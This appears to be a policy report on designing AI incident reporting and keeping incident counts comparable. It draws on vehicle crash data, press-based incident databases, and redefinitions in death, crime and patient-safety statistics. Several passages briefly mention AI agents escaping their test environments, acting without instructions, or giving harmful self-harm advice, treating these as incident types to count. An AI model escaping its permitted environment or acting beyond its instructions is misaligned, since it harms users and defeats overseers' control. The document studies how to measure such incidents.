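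Batch reports save more work when a company has many similar minor events. Each batch should list every event with its own date, which takes almost no extra work with software. If that is still too much work, a regulator could copy THOR and have each provider report minor events for one random month a year. The annual figures would then be less precise. A provider with five events in its month would get an estimate of 60 for the year, and chance alone would typically move that by about 27. The method is much better for estimating a total across hundreds of European providers than a figure for one company.

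The surgeons' study found that people report less when they never hear about reporting from colleagues. Feedback is inexpensive and may help with this. THOR's doctors can get newsletters, annual reports, online seminars and answers to their own questions about the data from the University of Manchester. This didn't prevent the decline during the pandemic, so feedback can't make up for a severe shortage of time.

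A single filing for several authorities would help large developers most, because one incident may be reportable in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. It could also reduce defensive filing. Takáts mentions that American banks became anxious when they thought too many bodies could fine them. The shared form would need a box for each jurisdiction, and the developer would tick those where it thinks the event qualifies, so that each authority could count only the events marked for it.

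Lowering the penalty for failing to report gives companies less reason to file defensively. Takáts also suggests a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record. A second kind of protection shields a company from punishment for what its report reveals, which gives it less reason to stay silent. GovAI's proposed safe harbour is closer to this second kind, which seems more urgent for AI developers because they are often reporting on themselves. But it would be wrong to protect a company that had knowingly ignored a danger. Protection could cover the act of reporting and the company's candour, while leaving victims free to sue over the harm.

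Takáts's other remedy, a fee for each report, would be a mistake for AI incidents. It could discourage a bank from reporting innocent customers, but it would give an AI developer another reason not to report its own failures. Rejecting reports that don't qualify, with a short explanation, would discourage needless reports with less risk of deterring valid ones, and would help companies learn where the threshold lies.

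## Automated vehicle crashes: changing thresholds and the need for mileage

Automated vehicles have the longest record of mandatory incident reporting of any kind of AI. California was collecting crash reports by 2014, and the US government followed in 2021. The federal rules have changed three times since then and have never required companies to report how far their vehicles drive.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the federal scheme through its Standing General Order, which covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A driver assistance system ("Level 2" in the industry's classification) steers and controls speed while a human stays attentive. NHTSA publishes separate data for each.

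### How the federal order changed

NHTSA issued the order on 29 June 2021 and replaced it on 12 August with the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). Further amendments took effect in May 2023 and June 2025. The definition of a crash has stayed much the same, as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Every version has required more reports about automated driving than about driver assistance.

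The table compares the last two versions of the order, based on the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) and NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Both versions require a report only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

| Rule | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 | Likely effect on counts |
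|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | 114 named companies | 106 named companies | Small |
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within one day | Within five days | Little effect on monthly totals |
| Airbag deployed | Within five days | Within five days | None |
| Vehicle towed away | Both technologies, within five days | Automated driving only, within five days | Fewer driver assistance reports |
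| Other property damage, automated driving | Every crash | Over $1,000, or less if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved; due the next month | Fewer automated driving reports |
| Two companies know of one crash | Both report | One reports, unless the other has different information | Fewer reports of the same crashes |
| Nothing to report | Monthly nil return | No filing | Silence becomes harder to interpret |

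Reporting may not change on the date an amendment takes legal effect. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the 2023 amendment formalized some changes NHTSA had already agreed to informally and others it already required in practice. Some companies had probably adjusted their filings months earlier, so marking a break in the data at May 2023 could put it in the wrong month.

The 2025 amendment was meant to reduce the work of reporting, and NHTSA estimates that companies now spend about 19,200 hours a year on it, down from 31,300. Companies no longer have to report many minor collisions, including most of those in which another driver bumped into a stationary robotaxi, because these reports rarely helped investigators. That is reasonable if the aim is to find defects. The amendment also ended nil returns, which companies filed when they had no crashes to report, although NHTSA still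 looks for missing reports in police records, news stories and complaints.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep its crash reporting order unchanged for now. One reason it gave for keeping the 30-second rule was that a different window could make trends hard to compare with those under earlier versions. More changes may come, since the order runs for three years from April 2025 and NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation.

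### Counts on either side of the 2025 change

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, combined the old and new federal files for automated driving. After removing duplicates and out-of-scope events, Jang had 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, about 20 a month, and 1,622 from January 2025 to August 2026, about 81 a month.

The count therefore quadrupled even though the definition narrowed partway through the later period. Fleet growth is the most likely explanation. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the data, had driven about 171 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. Someone looking only at the total would conclude that the new $1,000 threshold had no effect, or even increased reporting. Measuring the threshold's effect requires applying both definitions to the same crashes.

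NHTSA expects about 3,704 driver-assistance crash reports a year under the new rules, or roughly 309 a month, and says the reports received so far are consistent with this. Any difference between that figure and earlier years' counts would reflect several changes at once, because crashes that qualified only because of a tow no longer count, duplicates have been removed, and more cars have the technology.

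NHTSA's figure of 5,425 automated driving reports a year is a forecast of paperwork, not a count of filings. It is higher than the 3,773 filings in Jang's data, which cover about five years.

NHTSA also divides the data between an archived file and a new one, which can distort trends. According to its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the new file contains information that companies submitted from 16 June 2025 onwards, so it should include a May crash that a company reported in July. Crashes from June 2025 are split between the two files. The archived file used in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) includes crashes up to that month, and the newer file used in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) starts in the same month. A chart of either file alone would show too few crashes for June.

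NHTSA also changed its charts, which used to classify a crash by the equipment the company said the vehicle had and now classify it by the system that was reportedly switched on. Some companies had labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct these entries. A correction can move a crash from one series to the other years after it happened.

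### Reports are not crashes

Jang's 3,773 filings included 437 superseded versions of reports. After further exclusions, 3,031 reports remained, describing 2,668 separate incidents. Many of the duplicate reports of the same incident came from pairs of companies involved in the same vehicles, such as Cruise and its owner General Motors. If two such companies merged their reporting teams, the number of reports could fall even if the number of crashes did not change.

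Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes. NHTSA warns that most cars with driver assistance are privately owned, and that a manufacturer whose cars transmit little data may learn of a crash late or never. NHTSA therefore cautions against assuming that the reports are statistically representative of all crashes. Data access also affects trends, because a carmaker that adds data links to its new models will probably report more crashes each year as those models replace older ones.

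Another problem is treating a company's response to an event as a sign of its severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the automated vehicle was disproportionately the one that was stationary when hit. Fleet operators send a tow truck whenever a vehicle can't resume driving itself, even if the only fault is a sensor knocked out of alignment. When any tow counts as a sign of severity, 1,052 of 2,450 incidents are severe, compared with 384 when only tows of the other vehicle count.

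A definition of an AI incident could repeat this mistake. If an incident qualifies because the developer shut down an agent or withdrew a model, more cautious developers will report more incidents. A definition based on what the agent did or damaged is less likely to have this problem.

Whether a crash counts as "driverless" depends on how the company fills in the form. When the front seat is empty, Waymo enters "none" for the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 marked "none", and 455 of them were Waymo's. Including crashes with remote operators added 120 from other companies, for a total of 576. AI developers could similarly disagree about whether an agent is unsupervised when an engineer can see its work but rarely looks. Developers should report what the person could see and do, and the regulator should decide whether the agent counts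 as unsupervised.

### What California's mileage adds

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that crash counts without mileage can't show which system is safer. NHTSA gives the same warning, but in 2026 it declined to require companies to report mileage. It said that its crash-reporting order is an early-warning system that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can request mileage when it investigates a company.

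California requires companies that test automated vehicles on its public roads to report collisions within ten days and total autonomous miles every year, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. The collision reports also let them check a press-based incident count against an official one, which they can't yet do for chatbots or AI agents. NHTSA wants federal rules to replace what it calls a patchwork of state requirements. If a federal rule displaced California's reports without collecting mileage, researchers would lose the data they need to calculate that rate.

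Abraham and colleagues tested the AI Incident Database by comparing its monthly count of automated vehicle incidents with the monthly number of collisions reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025. The paper gives this overlap as 85 months, although those dates span only 74.

The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so one series accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never produced a statistically significant correlation. The highest was 0.199, at a shift of two months.

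The team also gave every month in each series one of six labels, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The labels matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses the extra agreement as a share of the most that was possible:

**kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and those months received a label that never applied to California's series. In the other 39 months, the labels matched 13 times, or one in three, compared with about one in five by chance. That is better agreement than the kappa implies, but still too weak to guide policy.

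A search for sudden shifts in level gave a similar result. California's series had five and the database had three, two of which coincided with shifts in California's. The database did not show California's shifts in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, which the team links to changes in testing during the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise's operations.

Mileage was available from December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period the number of incidents was almost flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been steady, chance would produce a slope at least that steep about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents is explained by more driving rather than more dangerous driving. This is plausible, but the data are too noisy to establish that the vehicles became safer. If the incidents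 came from press reports, the rate would also fall as journalists lost interest in minor robotaxi crashes.

### How far to trust the comparison

California's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, so the official and press counts partly measure different things. Their weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that the press misses serious crashes. A fairer test would compare press reports with official reports of crashes that injured someone.

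The two series may also cover different vehicles and places. In a separate exercise, the team removed incidents involving Teslas, because humans were supervising them, and a few incidents from outside California. If the main comparison included those incidents, some of the mismatch came from events that California's rules did not cover. The study is limited to one technology in one state, most months have no press incidents, and the team presents the work as exploratory.

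Reading the news stories worked better than counting them. From the stories alone, the team identified Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival as a rival by June 2022 and its withdrawal after a crash in October 2023. Cruise's arrival and withdrawal roughly mark the start and end of the riskiest period in the official data. Anyone who follows the industry knows that history, so this was not a blind test, but it suggests that press-based databases can be used to detect new products and new kinds of harm, even when they can't measure how common these are.

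### Headline growth in press-based databases

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, like the AI Incident Database, collects news reports. Its monthly totals, which include hazards (potential dangers) as well as incidents, have been rising. Mengesha and colleagues warn that both sources are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow or widespread harm.

When the search for cases involving chatbots and self-harm was repeated in the OECD monitor, it returned eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The increase in entries mostly reflected more news coverage of the subject.

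Such databases can still shape public opinion quickly. Abraham and colleagues recall that the AI Incident Database published a blog post in 2026 calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported in a headline that a study had found deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale". The post was an informal round-up of incidents, and a count of news stories couldn't establish the claim, though it may well be true.

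Mengesha and colleagues also estimated that Americans had 4 million conversations with the chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024, with 2.4 million bad responses, and 12 million in 2025, with 4 million bad responses. The number of bad responses therefore rose by about two-thirds, while the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%.

The two estimates are more useful than a tenfold rise in news entries, but they are not independent. The team calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate based on OpenAI's figures, so dividing by the number of conversations gives that failure rate back. The apparent improvement depends entirely on OpenAI's tests, which used "challenging" conversations, and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. Checking it would require a count of harmful responses from another source, such as an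 audit of randomly chosen conversations.

### What could take the place of miles

A mile is a convenient unit because its length doesn't change over time, although driving a mile in a busy city is riskier than driving one on an empty road. General AI systems have no such unit. In the invented example below, incidents rise from 100 to 150 in a year, and the apparent change in risk depends on what the incidents are divided by.

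| Measure of use | Growth in use | Change in incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.2 times | Up 25% |
| Tasks | 1.5 times | No change |
| Agent hours | 3 times | Down 50% |
| Tokens | 10 times | Down 85% |

**User counts** are the easiest figures to find, because companies like to announce them. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. But someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as someone who has agents working all day. If existing customers hand more work to agents, incidents can increase while the number of users stays flat, and AI will seem to have become more dangerous.

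**Tokens**, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, reflect the amount of computing more closely, and companies already count them for billing. But a model that reasons at greater length can use many more tokens on the same job, which would lower the incident rate per token without making customers any safer. A more efficient model would raise the rate by using fewer tokens. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their totals are hard to add up.

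**Agent hours** suit incidents in which an agent acts without permission, since more can go wrong in a longer run. But if agents double in speed and cause the same number of incidents per job, incidents per hour will double. One agent may also start 50 others, so the rule has to specify whether an hour in which 50 agents work side by side counts as one hour or 50. It also has to specify whether time spent waiting for a person's reply counts.

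**Tasks** are closest to what customers care about, because customers can compare the risk of a task with the benefit of finishing it. They are also the hardest to define. Correcting a sentence and rewriting a large program could each count as one task, and a company could lower its incident rate by splitting long jobs into short ones. As agents take on longer work, the risk per task may rise even if the risk for a given amount of work is falling.

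Different kinds of harm need different measures. The number of conversations about self-harm is a sensible divisor for incidents of bad advice on that subject, while agent hours are better for incidents in which agents escape their test environments. For agents, a regulator could also ask for the number of actions that change something outside the model, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. This number would depend less on how fast or wordy an agent is, but it would count deleting a temporary file the same as deleting a hospital's records, which is far riskier.

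The regulator should publish incident rates using at least two measures of use, such as agent hours and tasks, and keep the definitions of those measures fixed for several years. An improvement is easier to believe if both rates fall. If they move in opposite directions, readers will know that the trend depends on the measure.

### Working without exposure data

Only a few vehicle operators publish their mileage, so Jang tried a method that doesn't need it. The study compared the mix of crash types among driverless vehicles with the mix in a national sample of police-recorded crashes. For driverless vehicles, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. This comparison can't show whether driverless vehicles crash less overall, because doubling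 their crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

Jang used the number of times a vehicle is struck from behind as a proxy for exposure, since a vehicle that drives more gives other drivers more chances to hit it. In the more severe crashes, driverless vehicles rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, compared with 100 for human drivers. The method would make driverless vehicles look safer than they are if they braked abruptly and caused others to hit them.

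An AI regulator could try something similar by comparing how often agents delete the wrong files with how often cloud outages interrupt them. Outages happen for reasons unrelated to the agents' judgement, but the number of interrupted jobs grows with use. If wrongful deletions doubled while interruptions stayed level, increased use would be unlikely to explain the rise. The comparison would fail if cloud services became more reliable in the same year.

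### Why both halves need the same scope

A rate makes sense only if every incident in the numerator came from use that the denominator includes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* comes close to this for Waymo by matching 648 crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 with about 116 million miles in the same four cities. Its figures give the following rates:

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
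|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

Austin's estimated crash rate is more than three times Phoenix's, but the difference may partly reflect how the study counted miles. It estimated total miles from Waymo's published milestones and divided them according to each city's share of all miles up to December 2025. This method assigns too few miles to a city where service grew recently. If Waymo had driven 15 million miles in Austin during the period, the rate there would be 4.9. The miles also cover only trips without a human driver, whereas the study selected crashes by whether the automated system was on. Any crash during a test with a human at the wheel would therefore raise the rate, even though the test's miles weren't counted.

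Comparisons between two groups also need the same threshold for counting an event. Companies must report many crashes to NHTSA that nobody would report to the police. In Jang's data for 2021 to 2024, only 28% to 36% of the incidents seemed serious enough for a police report. Comparing all the incidents per mile with police-reported crashes per mile for human drivers would make automated vehicles look roughly three times as dangerous as a fair comparison would.

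California's AI mandate could produce the same errors. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, so dividing such incidents by customers' agent hours would leave out the use that caused them. A developer that did more internal testing would then seem to have a more dangerous product. Cal OES already plans to record whether an incident involved internal use, so it could ask developers to split their agent hours the same way. Models that people download and run themselves need to be reported separately, because the developer can't count those hours even if it hears about an incident.

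The hours should also cover only the models subject to the mandate and only the period in which the incidents happened. Developers may regard these totals as trade secrets, so Cal OES could collect them in confidence and publish only an industry-wide index, with the first year set at 100. Readers could then calculate the change in incidents per agent hour without learning any one company's hours.

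## Counting under the old and new definitions together

If the case definition changes partway through a trend, making the counts comparable requires double classification, which means sorting the same events under both the old and the new definition. Exposure data can't correct for this change. The comparability ratio is the count under the new definition divided by the count under the old one.

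A ratio of 1.5 means the new definition covers 50% more events than the old one. An analyst can multiply an old count by the ratio to convert it to the new definition, or divide a new count by the ratio to convert it to the old one. Because both counts come from the same events, changes in AI use, danger or willingness to report can't affect the ratio.

### One year of deaths, coded twice

American death statistics follow the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has been revised roughly every ten years since 1900. The United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999. The tenth has about 8,000 categories, compared with about 5,000 in the ninth, and it changed some of the rules for choosing one underlying cause when a death certificate lists several conditions.

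Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured how the change of revision affected cause-of-death counts. They took deaths from 1996, which already had codes under the ninth revision, and coded them again under the tenth. Software coded most of the records but rejected about a fifth, and staff coded only 13,703 of those by hand in time for the preliminary results. Those results therefore cover 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%.

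| Cause of death | Ninth revision | Tenth revision | Ratio | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.554 | 1.540 to 1.568 |
| Septicaemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.195 | 1.187 to 1.203 |
| Homicide | 12,308 | 12,287 | 0.998 | 0.997 to 0.999 |
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 0.996 | 0.995 to 0.997 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.698 | 0.695 to 0.702 |
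| Syphilis | 33 | 21 | 0.636 | 0.404 to 0.869 |

Pneumonia is often the last complication of another illness. The tenth revision treats it as a consequence of many more conditions than the ninth did, so coders more often record the other illness as the cause of death. The Alzheimer's count rose because the ninth revision required a definite diagnosis. If a doctor wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia", the death was counted under presenile dementia in the ninth revision but is counted as Alzheimer's disease in the tenth.

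Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio, 0.6982, gives 64,144, so on the same basis the fall was only 0.7%. Without this adjustment, someone running a vaccination programme could have mistakenly claimed to have saved about 28,000 lives.

Most of the limits in the table are narrow because the counts are large. Syphilis accounted for only 33 deaths, so the new revision could have removed anywhere from 13% to 60% of them from that category. The figures for some rare causes, such as measles and malaria, were too unreliable to print.

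These limits account for chance but not bias, and the sample was not random because the software tended to reject records of unusual deaths. Anderson and colleagues argue that this matters little for common causes, because a heart disease death, for example, should move between categories the same way whether or not the software could read the record. They excluded causes that the sample clearly represented poorly.

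As with the Lyme totals, a net figure doesn't show how many cases entered or left a category. Kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under both revisions, but some deaths may have left the category while an equal number entered it. If a new AI definition dropped ten injuries and added ten data leaks, the ratio would be 1 even though the series would count different kinds of incidents.

Changing the instructions for applying a definition can change the ratio, even when the definition stays the same. Under the tenth revision, coders could at first count a motor vehicle death only if the death certificate mentioned a "motor" vehicle, which gave a ratio of 0.85. American officials then decided that an accident on a road was enough, and the ratio rose to 0.98. Whenever regulators revise guidance, such as the European Commission's guidance on Article 73, they should therefore classify some incidents under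 both the old and new versions.

### How a ratio can create a false trend

A ratio is calculated from one year's events, so its accuracy for other years depends on the mix of events staying the same. For Alzheimer's disease, the mix was already changing. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths coded to Alzheimer's under the ninth revision rose by 6%, while deaths coded to presenile dementia rose by 32%. The tenth revision puts nearly all the deaths from both groups in one category. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio would be at least 1.69 with 1998 data and could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 with 1999 data.

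Using the 1996 ratio of 1.55, an analyst would convert the 22,725 Alzheimer's deaths of 1998 to about 35,300 on the new basis. The ratio of 1.69 gives about 38,400. Comparing the lower figure with the count for 1999 would add a false rise of about 9% to the real change.

The same thing could happen if a regulator added near misses to an AI definition that had covered only actual harm. Suppose it double-classifies the first year's reports and then uses the ratio to estimate the old count in the second year:

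| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that meet the new definition | 50 | 60 |
| Of these, reports that also meet the old definition | 20 | 20 |
| Near misses | 30 | 40 |
| True comparability ratio | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Old-basis count estimated with the year 1 ratio | 20 | 24 |

Harmful incidents numbered 20 in both years and only near misses grew, but dividing 60 by 2.5 gives 24, so harmful incidents appear to have risen by 20%. The error can also hide a real change. If harmful incidents had doubled to 40 while near misses fell to 20, the total would still be 60 and the estimate still 24.

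Small numbers make this worse. The ratio of 2.5 is exact for the first year's reports but only approximate for the second year's, even if the underlying mix stays the same. With 20 harmful incidents out of 50, the long-run ratio could plausibly be between about 1.9 and 3.7. The second year's 60 reports could therefore correspond to between about 16 and 32 harmful incidents.

As the AIDS revision showed, one correction may not suit every group. The CDC warns against automatically applying its national ratios to a single age group, race or sex, because the mix of causes differs between groups. An AI developer that reports mostly near misses would look more harmful than it was if a regulator divided its total by an industry-wide ratio.

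### Two columns for the same crime

A regulator can avoid relying on an old ratio by counting under both definitions every year, as the FBI did for several years after it redefined rape. For more than 80 years, its main statistics had used the definition "carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". The new definition, which took effect in January 2013, includes male victims, other forms of penetration, and cases where the attacker used no physical force but the victim did not consent.

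Most police agencies sent the FBI only totals, which could not be recounted under a new definition. But 6,328 of the 18,415 agencies sent a record of each crime, and these records already listed the newly included offences separately. The FBI's *Rape addendum* therefore applied both the old and new definitions of rape to the same 2013 records. It counted 26,994 offences under the old definition and 38,250 under the new one, a ratio of about 1.42. The FBI cautioned that these agencies were not a representative sample of the country.

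It also published national estimates under both definitions. The table gives some of the figures from the FBI's *Crime in the United States by Volume and Rate per 100,000 Inhabitants*, with the ratio for each year:

| Year | Old definition | New definition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85,141 | not available | |
| 2013 | 82,109 | 113,695 | 1.38 |
| 2015 | 91,261 | 126,134 | 1.38 |
| 2017 | 99,708 | 135,666 | 1.36 |
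| 2019 | 98,213 | 139,815 | 1.42 |

Comparing the 2012 figure under the old definition with the 2013 figure under the new one gives a rise of 34%, but using the old definition for both years gives a fall of 4%. From 2013 to 2019 the two definitions give fairly similar rises, 20% under the old and 23% under the new.

The ratio may look steadier than it was. Some police agencies couldn't update their computer systems in time and kept reporting under the old definition. In its state tables for 2013, the FBI scaled such figures up or down using percentages from the detailed records. If the national estimates rely on similar scaling, that scaling partly determines the ratio.

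Someone may also add the two published columns together, as the FBI did on its own website. According to an FBI notice reproduced in Illinois State Police's *Updated Rape Information on the CDE* (2024), the site's totals for 2017 to 2023 were too high by 455,040, or about half. Because the error grew over time, the displayed total rose by 14%, from 174,975 in 2017 to 198,687 in 2023, while the correct count fell by 8%, from 130,236 to 120,437. An authority that publishes an AI series under two definitions should label one column as the total and state that the other counts some of the same events.

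In 2016 the FBI decided to stop reporting under the old definition of rape from 2017, although one national table continued to use it. When it released its 2024 figures, the FBI moved its violent crime totals for 2013 onwards to the new definition but left those for 2005 to 2012 on the old one, so the series now has a break at 2013. Violent crime fell by 4.0% that year on the earlier figures, but by only 1.4% if the extra rapes under the new definition are counted in 2013 and not in 2012.

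### Two systems with no link between them

England replaced its national system for recording patient safety incidents and ran the old and new systems side by side for three years. It still has no comparability ratio, because nobody can match the reports in one system to those in the other.

The old system, the National Reporting and Learning System, began in 2003 and collected about 30 million records. Its replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events, opened in July 2021, and the old system closed at the end of June 2024 because its technology was ageing. According to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026), official statistics from the old system last appeared in October 2022, and publication resumed in April 2025 with data from the new one. The report fills in the missing period.

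It compares average monthly counts from the old system, for January 2021 to September 2023, with those from the new system for July to December 2024:

| Physical harm to the patient | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +30% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

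NHS England considers a real increase in harm unlikely. Under the old system, somebody checked the level of harm before the data became available, whereas reports now arrive immediately and hospitals can correct them later. Staff unfamiliar with the new system may choose the wrong level or give less priority to recording minor incidents. The mix of organisations that report has changed, and NHS England has clarified the definitions of the harm levels, although the levels stayed nearly the same.

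The quotient of 1,273 and 558, 2.28, isn't a comparability ratio because the two figures cover different incidents in different years, and several things changed between them. Using 2.28 to adjust the old figures would assume that no part of the rise was real.

Most organisations seem to have kept sending reports to the old system after they joined the new one, so the three-year overlap could have provided a true ratio between the two systems' counts. If each incident had carried the same number in both systems, analysts could have compared how each system recorded it. But the systems aren't directly linked and their records are mainly free text, so NHS England doesn't yet know how often organisations reported the same incident to both systems or different incidents to each.

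Adding the counts from the two systems doesn't make the trend comparable. The combined count fell 9%, from 288,405 in June 2024 to 263,165 in July, just as the old system closed. Some of that fall may be due to duplicates disappearing.

An AI regulator that replaces its reporting portal, or hands over to a federal one, should therefore give each incident an identifier that works in both the old and new systems. Having developers report the same incidents to both systems for a few months would be more useful than three years of unlinked reports.

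### Recording the criteria separately

The best way to keep counts comparable is to ask about each criterion separately on the form, and to keep asking when the definition changes. In the near-miss example, a permanent question about whether anyone was harmed would show 20 reports of harm in each year, so the regulator would not need to estimate the count under the old definition.

A form for AI agents might ask how many people suffered injuries and how serious they were, what any damage cost, whether the agent acted without instructions, and whether it left the environment it had permission to use. A case definition is then a rule for combining the answers. These four invented incidents show how it works:

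| Incident | People injured | Damage | Left its permitted environment | Injury only | Injury or escape | Injury or damage over $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | no | counts | counts | counts |
| B | 0 | $40,000 | yes | | counts | counts |
| C | 0 | none | yes | | counts | |
| D | 3 | $2,000 | no | counts | counts | counts |
| Total | | | | 2 | 4 | 3 |

If the regulator changes the definition, it can recalculate every earlier year for which it has the same answers and the same range of reports. The FBI's detailed crime records worked this way. According to the FBI, agencies using them needed only minor wording changes when the definition of rape changed, because the records already contained the necessary information.

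Forms should ask for numbers wherever possible. If a form asks only whether an incident passed the current threshold, nobody can apply a different one later. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and that the state then adopted California's definition, which sets it at more than 50.

Some answers will be uncertain when the company files its report. Sidhu and colleagues' classification scheme for AI failures marks each label as "known" or "potential". A reporting form could offer these two options and "not yet investigated". The regulator could then publish one count of known cases and another that also includes potential ones. Every question on the form also needs an answer, even when one criterion already makes the incident reportable. Otherwise, the count under the old definition will become less complete,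 as it did after the AIDS definition was revised.

Criterion fields can't preserve an old series by themselves. They describe only the incidents that companies report, so if a new definition drops a category, companies will stop reporting those events. A regulator that narrows its definition would have to keep requiring a short report of the dropped events, at least from some companies. Fields also can't record something nobody thought to ask about. A question added in 2029 about a newly noticed kind of failure won't show how common it was in 2027.

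Companies may also answer the same question differently over time, as the English harm levels suggest. Sending them the same invented incidents every year, not only before a mandate starts, would test for this. If they classify more of those incidents as "acted without instructions" than the year before, they are interpreting the question differently.

A longer form takes more work and may increase reporting fatigue. This is a reasonable objection to asking 40 questions, but eight or ten would cover most of the criteria in the current American and European definitions. Developers already have to investigate many of the facts they would report, to decide whether an incident qualifies.

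With such fields, the regulator can still publish a comparability ratio every year, but only to describe the reports. In the earlier example, a rise from 2.5 to 3.0 would mean that near misses had become a larger share of the reports.

### Other ways to keep a series comparable

| Tool | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A core category that never changes, such as deaths | It leaves out most incidents | Events are too rare, or people judge the cause differently |
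| Numbered definitions | Every report needs a version number | Companies use the wrong version or switch at different times |
| Changes on fixed dates, with notice | New hazards may wait months for a rule | Companies switch early or late |
| Reclassification of old records | Storage, staff time and privacy risks | The old evidence no longer exists |
| Marked breaks | Very little | Readers or software join the series anyway |

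Deaths are an attractive core category because people rarely disagree about whether someone has died. In the American coding study, the counts for suicide and homicide barely changed between revisions. But the largest rise in England was in fatal incidents, because someone also has to decide whether the incident contributed to the death, and that judgement can change with the staff and the software.

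AI deaths are also likely to be too few to show a trend. A core category such as "an agent entered another organisation's computer system without permission" would include more incidents and need less judgement about causes. England has a similar core list, called Never Events, of serious mistakes such as operating on the wrong part of the body. According to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*, monthly counts have appeared since 2014, including during the period when the main statistics stopped. A core list is useful for trends only while its contents stay the same, so additions should go in a separate list.

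Giving each definition a version number helps because organisations rarely switch to a new definition at the same time. When some American police agencies adopted the new definition of rape partway through 2013, the FBI treated them in several tables as if they had used it all year. In other tables, the FBI's software couldn't separate the old and new figures. A version number on every report would have allowed the FBI to divide the year correctly.

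The version number should refer to a complete text, including the guidance and examples in force at the time. Anyone should still be able to look up that text. NHS England does some of this. It lists the start and end dates of three versions of its system for serious incidents, and numbers the set of questions used in the new national system. It also notes that fields can change or disappear between versions of the serious incident system. A version number can identify these changes but can't correct for them.

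A change of definition is easier to handle when it takes effect on a fixed date, preferably at the start of a year. The United States applied the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases to deaths from the beginning of 1999, so each calendar year has a single set of codes. England's serious incident system changed versions on 20 May 2015, so that year's figures are split between two versions. AI incidents should be counted under the definition in force when they happened. Otherwise, if the definition changed on 1 January, two identical incidents from December could be counted differently because one company filed in December and the other in January.

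Notice gives companies time to prepare, but even a long notice period may be too short for some. The FBI approved its new definition in December 2011, more than a year before it took effect, and some agencies still weren't ready. The delay is a bigger problem for AI, because a regulator that learns of a serious new hazard in February may not want to wait until the following January. The regulator could require reports at once and list them separately until the new definition took effect.

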